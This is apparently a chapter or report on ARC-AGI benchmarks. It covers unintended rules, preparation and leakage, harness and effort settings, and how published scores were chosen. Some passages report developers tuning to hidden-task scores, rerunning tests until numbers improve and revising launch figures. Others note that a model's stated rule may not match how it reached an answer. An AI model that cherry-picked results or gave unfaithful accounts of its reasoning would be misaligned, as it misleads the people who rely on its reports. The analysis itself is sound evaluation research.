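Beger and colleagues also report that models often give answers that contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time, compared with 99.1% when both were correct. A large gap is to be expected, because a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer.

A more informative measure is how often models failed after writing a correct program. Across the five models on ARC-AGI-1, the published counts show that they failed 16% of the time when making up a pair and 10% of the time when working backwards, and that they misjudged 7% of the candidate pairs. These are real inconsistencies, but the model had written its program in a different conversation and couldn't consult it.

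The extra tests separate models that score similarly on the usual measure. Gemini and Claude solved nearly the same share of ARC-AGI-1 grids, but the share of tasks on which Gemini passed all five tests was 21 percentage points higher than Claude's. Kimi had the lowest grid accuracy but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax.

No people took the five tests, so the results don't show that models do worse than people. For P-ARC, a few team members checked only that someone other than the author could find the right output grid. Many people who understand a rule would also fail to write a Python program for it.

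### False theories and symbolic notes in ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can examine more in the interactive games because they can replay every move alongside the model's recorded reasoning. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

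The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one key turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out how to use the two actions together.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 confused ls20, a game about combining keys, with the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."

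A model can also pass a game level with a false theory of how the game works, much as it can get a right grid from an unintended rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered. On a puzzle with a single test grid, the first success would have earned full marks, but later levels of a game can show that the model's theory is false.

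The two models also failed in different ways, which their near-zero scores don't show. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept switching to other ideas, including Tetris and Pong. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory faster, but the theory was often wrong.

Four months later, ARC Prize described quite different behavior in GPT-6 Astra, which wrote notes in its own shorthand to record objects, rules and plans. One note from the game s5i5 began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which gives the level, the rotation of a part and the lengths of the mechanisms. Other notes listed the screen position of each control and the order in which to lengthen and shorten the mechanisms. Opus 4.7 had failed to connect an action to a goal in this way in cd82.

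The spring analysis is stronger evidence about how the models reasoned than the September account. It compared runs against a known strategy and looked for failures, although GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special analysis mode, not the scored runs. The September account presents a few impressive notes and doesn't report how often Astra's notes were wrong. In the runs that scored up to 99.9%, the harness also preserved reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see.

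The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating but says outsiders don't know how robust the capability is. The score is some evidence of robustness, since an AI with false theories would probably have got stuck on later levels, as Opus 4.7 did. It doesn't show whether Astra could build equally good models of messier situations.

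An accurate simulation of a game doesn't guarantee good play, because a program can reproduce every move so far without capturing the goal of the game. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 use programs that simulated the public games. In one set-up, the system automatically repaired the program whenever its predictions failed. This made the simulations much more accurate, but Claude scored 83.1, compared with 88.5 when it chose when to request a program. Each set-up had only one run, so the gap could be partly luck.

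### Rules that fit but were not intended

A puzzle's few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so it may seem unfair to count an unintended rule against a model. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules aren't incorrect, though they differ from the ones the designers intended.

Still, the choice of rule mattered for o3's score. The published shares imply that in text runs with Python, its intended rules led to the right grid 96% of the time, compared with 55% for its unintended rules. Some of this gap is expected, because the intended rule determines which grid counts as right. But o3's unintended rules were also much less reliable on a new grid, and they account for about half of its wrong answers.

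ARC's own tasks may allow fewer rival rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They started from a program that solved the task and had a language model look for small changes that would reproduce a given wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers, for both people and models. They then ran the altered programs on the demonstrations.

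Only 1.7% of the human errors that could be reproduced came from a rule that fitted every demonstration. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 6.7%, on a smaller set of tasks. Rules that fitted only some of the demonstrations were far more common, at 20.9% for people and 40.0% for Qwen. So most of these wrong answers were mistakes, not valid alternatives. The method may miss some alternatives, though, because a rule about colour codes could look nothing like the correct program.

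People and models made broadly similar mistakes. Both tended to use rules that were too simple, and the most common error in both was relying on the wrong feature, such as an object's position when its rarity mattered. But they often failed on different tasks, which is direct evidence from ARC that the order of difficulty differs between people and models. Across the 400 training tasks, the rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30–0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49–0.82.

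A model that gives the right grid has solved the task, even if it used an unintended rule. But for predicting how the model will do on new tasks, it matters whether that rule would still work when the colours, sizes or positions change.

### How far to trust a stated rule

A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rule a model stated matched the grid it gave, and on text it did in 92–98% of cases, depending on the model. This excludes the worst mismatches, but the model may still have composed the rule after finding the answer by other means, as people may also do when they explain their answers.

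The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the same test grid three times, all three of the model's rules fell into the same class in only 54–56% of cases. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one run and shouldn't be read as the model's fixed strategy for that puzzle.

A better check is to change the puzzle so that rival rules lead to different grids, as in the invented test above, and see which grid the model produces. The test that replaced digits with symbols is a rough version of this, and its results suggest that the digits themselves matter. Until someone runs a more systematic check, the 27% for o3 should be treated as an estimate. Still, a model that had reasoned only about objects would be unlikely to describe its rule in terms of colour codes.

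### The charge of human-centred bias

Perhaps it is wrong to expect a machine to use human methods at all. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this bias, one of which is to treat every failure as a lack of competence, even when it has another cause. In one of their examples, people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received training and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The ConceptARC results with images are similar, since a model that states the intended rule but misreads the grid has not failed at abstraction.

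The other form is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, but a different one from ours. They argue that this model can add because its procedure is general, unlike a model that only looks up memorized sums and would fail on new ones.

Many of the unintended rules still fail by that standard. A rule based on colour codes gives a different answer if someone recolours the puzzle. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which works only when the bottom shape happens to have the smallest share.

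Other cases are less clear. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete magenta cells next to an empty area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as a shortcut because it relies on neighbouring cells instead of whole objects. But "outside" on a grid means roughly that an area connects to the edge, and the rule would work for enclosures of almost any shape. The 27% probably includes some general methods that only look unfamiliar, and the published figures don't separate these from the fragile shortcuts.

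*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this bias with the opposite error, anthropomorphism, or reading human traits into a model too easily. How much the charge of bias matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model can reason abstractly, critics shouldn't demand evidence that it reasons like a person. Only the stronger claim, that the model has the ability in the way people have it, requires a comparison of methods. The methods also matter in practice, because people can follow a model's explanations more easily when it uses concepts they share.

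## Checking how far a system was prepared for the test

A model can produce the intended rule of a puzzle by working it out from the demonstrations, or because it has already practised on fifty puzzles with nearly the same rule. An ARC score is supposed to show how a solver copes with something new, so the score means less if the solver has seen much of the test before. Preparation is hardly a problem in a knowledge test such as a history exam, because someone who studied hard knows more history, which is what the exam measures.

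Preparation can take several forms, and keeping the test tasks secret prevents only some of them:

| Before the test | What a high score can still show | Do hidden tasks prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks leaked and the model trained on them | Very little | Only while they stay hidden |
| The model trained on ARC's published tasks | It can solve new tasks that share ideas with the published ones | They only stop the model from recalling answers |
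| Developers generated many similar tasks and trained the model on them | It can solve puzzles of this kind | No |
| People who knew the format designed a system for it | Experts can build a solver for puzzles of this kind | No |

Developers are allowed to train their models on ARC's public training set, and only training on leaked test tasks is cheating. Chollet and colleagues write in their report on the 2025 competition that the public training tasks are meant to expose test-takers to all the core knowledge priors they will need. The problem is that readers of the score often assume the model had no practice on similar puzzles.

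### Published tasks in the training data

OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public training set, or about 300 tasks, as ARC Prize disclosed when it published the scores in December 2024. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had contributed to the scores of 76% and 88%. The semi-private tasks have different rules from the training tasks, so the model can't simply have looked up the answers. But 300 worked examples can also teach more general patterns, such as what usually counts as an object and which kinds of change the designers like to use.

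A year later, Chollet and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had written, in its reasoning about a puzzle, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC assigns to the two digits, but ARC Prize's prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Since the colour code is arbitrary, the model must have learned it in training.

Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model, and they call the result knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones. With knowledge-dependent overfitting, a reasoning model can adapt what it knows to slightly different problems, so thorough knowledge of the public tasks also raises the hidden score if the hidden tasks closely resemble them. They believe this is happening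 on both grid versions, but they can't tell whether developers intended it or how many points it adds.

The colour codes are good evidence that the model had learned the format, but they don't show that it had seen the hidden tasks. It could have learned the codes from ARC's software or papers about ARC, without training on any puzzles. The fact that 3 means green is also of little direct use in a task about, say, the largest shape.

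Two small systems give a rough idea of how much training on the published tasks can raise a score. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, starts with random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the published puzzles, including the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks but not their answers. It reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The two networks differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the extra puzzles. But Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set, which fits Chollet and colleagues' worry. This kind of preparation apparently helps much less on ARC-AGI-2.

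A more direct check for large models is to write new puzzles and compare scores on them with scores on public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus solved 95% of a set of new, unpublished rules and 91% of comparable public tasks. A model that relied on having seen the public tasks should have done worse on the new ones.

This result only suggests that Opus doesn't benefit from the public tasks more than another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does, because the researchers chose the 50 new rules so that Kimi would solve the same share of both sets (32%). If Kimi had seen the public tasks in training and scored higher on them as a result, the researchers would have had to pick easier new rules to match that score. Opus could then do well on the new rules even if its own public score was inflated too.

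### Millions of similar puzzles

ARC has too few tasks to train a large network well, so many competitors generate their own. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, trained its model on 3.26 million samples. At 2.7 minutes each, the average for ARC-AGI-2, a person working eight hours a day would need about 50 years to do them all. The samples include altered copies, so the number of different puzzles is smaller.

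Training on more puzzles doesn't always raise a model's score. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the 2026 competition, started with NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Training it further on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 new tasks from 12,000 rules and rejected any that a set of 12 simple tricks could solve, such as copying the input or swapping two colours. Models trained on these tasks did no better than the one trained further only on real tasks.

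One likely reason is that the generated puzzles didn't look much like ARC. They always had six colours, and the output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. NVARC's model had also been trained on millions of samples beforehand, so it may have had little left to learn from more. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much additional training helps than of how much the first million puzzles help.

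In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They distinguish it from leakage and don't regard it as misconduct, but they argue that it distorts comparisons between models because developers do it to different degrees. On a knowledge benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, newer open models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. After the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on relevant tasks, most of the advantage disappeared.

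The same remedy could work for ARC. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40%, and researchers then train both on the same 10,000 puzzles. If B rises to 59% and A stays at 60%, most of the original gap came from preparation. If B only reaches 45%, A probably has some advantage that practice doesn't provide. Anyone can do this with open models, but the developers of the leading commercial models would have to cooperate.

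### Hidden tasks and how they can leak

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires providers to sign agreements not to keep any data from the tests. These agreements protect the test only if providers honor them, because a request to a commercial model contains the puzzle. The request doesn't include the answer, but at 2.7 minutes per task, one person could solve all 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in a working day and write out the answers.

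ARC Prize has other safeguards. It keeps web search off, because a search query could leak a task onto the internet. If it finds that a company has targeted the hidden tasks, it can remove the results and permanently exclude the company. It also normally tests only commercial models whose providers earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects paying customers to push companies towards models that generalize. This last safeguard seems weak, since those companies also use benchmark scores to attract customers.

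Information about hidden tasks can also leak through the scores. A team that receives a score after every change can keep the changes that happen to suit those tasks, without seeing them. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private tasks. Scores from repeated runs of the same system, which was based on NVARC's model, had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. One set-up averaged 33.06% over five runs, but its best run scored 34.86%, so reporting only the best run would add 1.8 points by luck.

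For this reason, ARC Prize tells commercial providers that its tests are not "an iterative development tool". The competition's final ranking uses the private tasks instead of the semi-private ones, so teams can't tune their systems to the scores that decide the prizes.

None of this stops anyone from practising on similar puzzles. Competitors can't memorize the ARC-AGI-3 games because some of them are hidden (ARC Prize, 2026), but a team can still build a hundred games of its own in the same style.

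### Reading the gap between public and semi-private scores

A model that has memorized public tasks should do better on them than on hidden ones. ARC Prize therefore compares the two scores before it accepts a result from an open-source system. It allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The limits differ because the public and semi-private sets are more closely matched in some versions than in others. A system that wasn't specially prepared for the test should score higher on the public set of ARC-AGI-1 and about the same on both sets of ARC-AGI-2. According to the policy, it should score higher on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3.

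ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time, and its policy says that a narrowing gap can signal that the semi-private tasks have become more exposed. Some invented scores on ARC-AGI-1 show why this is possible and why it isn't proof:

| Preparation | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Public tasks | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| Public tasks and leaked semi-private tasks | 75% | 72% | 3 points |
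| A million similar puzzles | 75% | 71% | 4 points |

Training on the public tasks widens the gap between the public and semi-private scores, and a leak of the semi-private tasks closes it again. Practice on similar puzzles raises both scores but leaves the gap about the same, so someone who saw only the last two rows couldn't tell which model had cheated.

The gap can also narrow because a system improves, since there is less room for a gap as both scores approach 100%. At lower compute, o3-preview's gap was about 7 points. At higher compute, it scored 91.5% on the public tasks and 87.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 4 points. The model and the tasks were the same, so a new leak can't explain the change.

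Comparing failure rates partly avoids this problem. At lower compute, o3-preview failed 24.3% of the semi-private tasks and 17.2% of the public ones, so its failure rate was 1.4 times as high on the semi-private tasks. At higher compute, the ratio was about 1.5. By this measure, the semi-private tasks were still harder by about the same factor as before. A ratio that fell steadily from one model to the next would be more suspicious than a shrinking gap, although training on fewer public tasks could also lower the ratio.

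The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is very tight for sets of 120 tasks. If both sets were random draws from one large pool, the scores of a system that could solve half of such tasks would differ by more than 3 points about two times in three by chance alone. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this risk, but a system that exceeds the limit still hasn't necessarily overfitted.

On ARC-AGI-3, the limit is so wide that any system with two scores below 15% meets it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The difference is within the limit, but the policy predicts a difference in the opposite direction. This could mean that the public games are easier, as the technical paper on ARC-AGI-3 says, or that Sol had learned something about them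 in training, and the two scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Purpose-built systems in the 2026 competition

The ARC Prize competition is the clearest case of people building systems for this particular test. Entries to the ARC-AGI-2 track run without internet access on four graphics processors and have twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each. ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private tasks but announced that the top-scoring entry would win the grand prize even if it fell short, because this was the last official competition on ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026).

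The foundation released the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness, but the two results come from different sets of games.

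Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which adjusts a system to each task during the test.

NVARC's 2025 system shows how test-time adaptation works. It followed a design that a team called the ARChitects had used the year before:

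1. Before the competition, the team trains a small language model on millions of puzzle samples, so that it learns to write output grids directly.
2. During the test, the system trains the model again on the demonstrations of each new task.
3. The model then proposes several output grids, and the system discards those that the model considers unlikely.
4. The system also presents the puzzle in rotated and mirrored versions, and prefers answers that the model finds likely in all of them.

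Every step uses human knowledge of the format. The last step, for example, works because most ARC rules still make sense with the grid turned on its side.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score, 56.67%, by adapting a general reasoning model with 125 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their best version of NVARC's model scored 34.86%. The full general model left too little memory for working on many puzzles at once, so they removed 42% of its experts, the many small subnetworks that make up part of the model and of which only a few are active at a time. They chose which experts to remove partly by checking which ones were active on ARC training tasks. They also let the model write programs and check them against the demonstrations.

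In their work, a stronger general model and careful use of the available time mattered more than extra puzzle practice. With another general model, Qwen3.8-27B, they raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model without the researchers' changes or the time limit. But nobody outside the company that made Qwen knows how many ARC-style puzzles were in the model's training data.

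Other builders put their knowledge of the format into the program itself. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. Hand-written detectors for core knowledge guide its search for short programs that explain the demonstrations. The solver completed 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, and combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

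Zeng and colleagues built software for ARC-AGI-3 that leaves the model unchanged. It makes the model write a game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens on screen, and use the program to plan its moves. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. When the model scored poorly on a game, the researchers ran it again at a higher effort and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

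### What the success of narrow systems implies

In Chen's result, the system solved about nine in ten puzzles that its builder had never seen. If the private tasks stayed private, it had to find the rules rather than recall memorized answers. This is a real ability, but it may not extend beyond coloured grids.

Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. (Everyone can see this leaderboard during the competition, but according to Chollet and colleagues, its scores come from the semi-private tasks.) Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that could write software and discuss law, had scored 37.6% a year earlier. With so few parameters and no prior training, the smaller model can presumably do little besides the puzzles. A score in this range is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless the reader knows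 what kind of system produced it.

A high score still suggests that a general model can work out unfamiliar rules if the company didn't build it for ARC and gave it little practice. But companies rarely describe in detail how they prepared their models.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the accuracy target on the grid puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still required new scientific ideas. Eleven months later, Chen passed the target within the competition's strict limits. Either the new ideas arrived quickly, or engineering was enough for efficiency too. If Chen mostly adapted a strong open reasoning model, the result largely reflects how good those models have become. If the system learned only from generated puzzles, the result would show that people can reduce these puzzles to a trainable skill.

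Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so researchers can look for the answer. They could also test how narrow the winning system is by giving it puzzles with the same kinds of rules in another form, such as hexagonal grids or rows of symbols, without letting anyone adapt it first.

### The experience that people bring

People also bring experience to the test. Adults have spent decades looking at objects, counting things and finding patterns, and many have played hundreds of hours of video games. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no familiar symbols, but someone who has played a maze game will know to watch for patrols and to expect each level to build on the last. If we accept this experience in people, it may seem unfair to count training against a machine.

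The reply is right that nobody starts from zero, and this undermines any claim that the test measures reasoning without knowledge. In Chollet's definition, experience counts against people as well as machines. But ordinary life prepares people for the test only by accident, while competitors choose their training puzzles to raise the score. Most people have never solved an ARC task before their first session, and they may see a few worked examples, compared with NVARC's millions of samples.

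The survey of ARC-AGI-2 testers and the CogARC sessions are weak evidence that familiarity with puzzles also helps people less than one might expect. A better experiment would compare people who had practised on generated puzzles for several weeks with people who hadn't. If the practised group did much better, the published human baselines would describe unprepared people, and comparing them with heavily prepared machines would be misleading.

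Psychologists already apply this standard to people. Someone who takes the same kind of IQ test twice usually scores a little higher the second time, and psychologists generally attribute the gain to practice rather than to higher intelligence.

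## Holding the test conditions fixed

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra twelve times on the same 55 hidden games, changing only the reasoning effort and the harness. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

The grid puzzles leave less room for such differences, because a model gets the whole puzzle in one request and answers with a grid. A game can take hundreds of requests, and a language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to supply any information about the game so far.

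### One turn of a game

In ARC-AGI-3, a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a record of the game so far and the latest screen, as a 64×64 grid of colour codes. It also sends the current level and the legal actions.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a visible reply with its next action and any notes.
3. The harness finds the action in the reply and carries it out in the game. If the reply names several actions, the last one counts.
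4. The game returns a new screen. The harness adds the reply and the screen to the record, and the next turn begins.

The Provider Adapter harness carries a model's private reasoning over to the next turn whatever its reply contains, while the Standard harness does not carry it over. Suppose a model presses the "down" key and works out in private that it controls the blue block and that grey cells are walls, but replies only "Trying down." Under the Standard harness, the next turn's record contains that reply and the screens, so the model has to work out again which block it controls. It would have kept the insight only by writing it in the reply.

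The harnesses also treat long games differently. In July 2026, the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. Some games last much longer than that, and one of the notes that ARC Prize quotes from GPT-6 Astra comes from frame 708. The model loses any notes in the dropped messages unless it keeps copying them into new replies.

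The Provider Adapter harness instead uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. A third option is to store the complete history of a game and let the model search it with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's paper track with a system that does this.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning from earlier turns | discarded | kept |
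| Visible notes | kept if the model carries them forward | kept |
| Very long games | the oldest messages drop out (as of July 2026) | a summary replaces them |
| Running code or searching the web | off by default | off by default |
| Question it answers | How do models compare under the same minimal interface? | How well does a model do with its provider's own memory features? |

The official harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a new version of the default prompt, which is more explicit that models can pass notes to later turns. So scores from before and after that change don't come from quite the same test.

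### Two settings and a threefold score

The dispute over harnesses began after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. OpenAI found the score puzzling because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-unsolved mathematical problem about covering networks with loops, and had finished the game Pokémon FireRed.

OpenAI's staff looked through Sol's attempts at the ARC games and saw it think for a long time about each move but make little progress. They suspected that the harness was the cause, so they ran the public games again with two settings from OpenAI's own products, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text that a model writes). It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. It also spent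 less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

The tripling applies to the public games, not to the 7.8%. OpenAI reports the gain for both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, Sol went from about a quarter of the average tester's score to about four fifths, without any change to the model.

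A company that reruns a test of its own product has an interest in the result. But the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra later found a large effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use standardized settings, without provider-specific features, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If it had, the standardized settings didn't restrict every provider's model equally.

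This matters for the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which had taken the record five days earlier with 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed that lead to stronger logical reasoning. Some of the lead may have come from the interface instead. We can't tell from OpenAI's 38.3%, because that score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the official runs, Sol also ran at maximum effort, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short.

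### Near-perfect scores with outside harnesses

Opus 5 soon scored far higher with other developers' software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level with a general-purpose, open-source agent toolkit. According to The Next Web, Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98% on the public games with the software by Zeng and colleagues, which makes models write a game's rules as a program.

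Outside developers can't download the semi-private games, so these scores presumably all come from the public ones. That alone can't explain a gap of nearly 70 points for Opus 5, since even ARC Prize's generous limit for the difference between the two sets is 15 points. Most of the gap must come from the software, from extra attempts or from tuning to games developers could study.

Strands Agents also calls its harness "minimal", but the term is imprecise. Two short, simple harnesses can still differ in whether the model keeps its reasoning or can run code.

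Outside software doesn't help on every game, either. According to the technical paper on ARC-AGI-3, the harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game left it at 0% on another, bp35. A harness's average score on a few familiar games can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it under both harnesses and announced that it would report both from then on. The scores and costs below are for the semi-private games:

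| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

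The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness, but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter harness. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher under the Provider Adapter harness than it did under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Oddly, at the low end of the Standard scores, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Each score comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of the gap. It may also be that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. At low effort, the model may do some of its thinking in private and lose it after every move. ARC Prize hasn't explained the result, but anyone could test this second explanation on the public games by comparing the notes in the published replays.

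Whatever the cause, the names of the effort levels are not a reliable scale. Someone who saw only the scores for maximum, high and low effort would reasonably have predicted less than 17.5% for "none". Guessing Opus 5's score at maximum effort from its score at high effort is just as risky. "High" also may not mean the same amount of work at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

More effort also usually made the run cheaper, probably because every move requires another request with a long record of the game. More thinking can therefore lower the total cost if it reduces the number of moves. The low-effort run on the Standard harness was an exception. It cost less than the medium one, perhaps because the model got stuck early and reached the action limit sooner.

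ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on games that Astra solved under both. Across 167 such cases (each a game at one effort level), the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard runs, and ARC Prize reports that they were about 3.66 times as fast overall. The token figure covers about a third of the 480 possible cases (80 games at six effort levels) and leaves out the games that Astra could solve only with its memory features.

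### How a budget can change a score

At retail prices, the twelve runs in the table cost about $358,500 in total, which helps explain why ARC Prize doesn't repeat each run and average the results. All twelve exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so ARC Prize evidently made an exception for Astra.

Enforcing the limit could have changed the scores greatly. At the average cost per game, $10,000 would have paid for about 21 of the 55 games in the maximum-effort run on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect when a model can't produce a full set of results. If that rule had applied here, Astra could not have scored above 38%.

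After Claude Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 on the semi-private games, ARC Prize announced a hard spending limit for each game. A dollar limit makes a model's score depend partly on its price. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same budget buys only 40% as many Astra tokens. If a provider halved its prices, its model could play for longer and might score higher without being any better at the games.

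The cost figures also depend on the prices a customer would pay, which may be far from what it costs the company to run the model.

### Choosing among twelve scores

OpenAI had twelve official scores to choose from, one for each combination of two harnesses and six effort levels. The opening of its launch post gave the 99.9%, which came from the run at high effort, without naming the harness. According to The Next Web, the draft sent to journalists before the launch had given 98.6%, the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort.

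Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web did too, but later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With memory features, the closest available comparison is 38.3% for Sol and 98.6% for Astra, although Sol's figure comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games. Astra is far ahead either way, but comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates the gap.

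OpenAI changed other figures in the launch post after publication. The business magazine Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Sol's score on ExploitBench, for example, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the new figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI.

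Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more forgiving. He told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while model versions and harnesses are still changing, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score. This would help readers whichever explanation is right.

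### When the order of two models flips

Astra and Sol come out in the same order under either kind of test, but some models don't. Under the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra, and under the Provider Adapter harness it comes second:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
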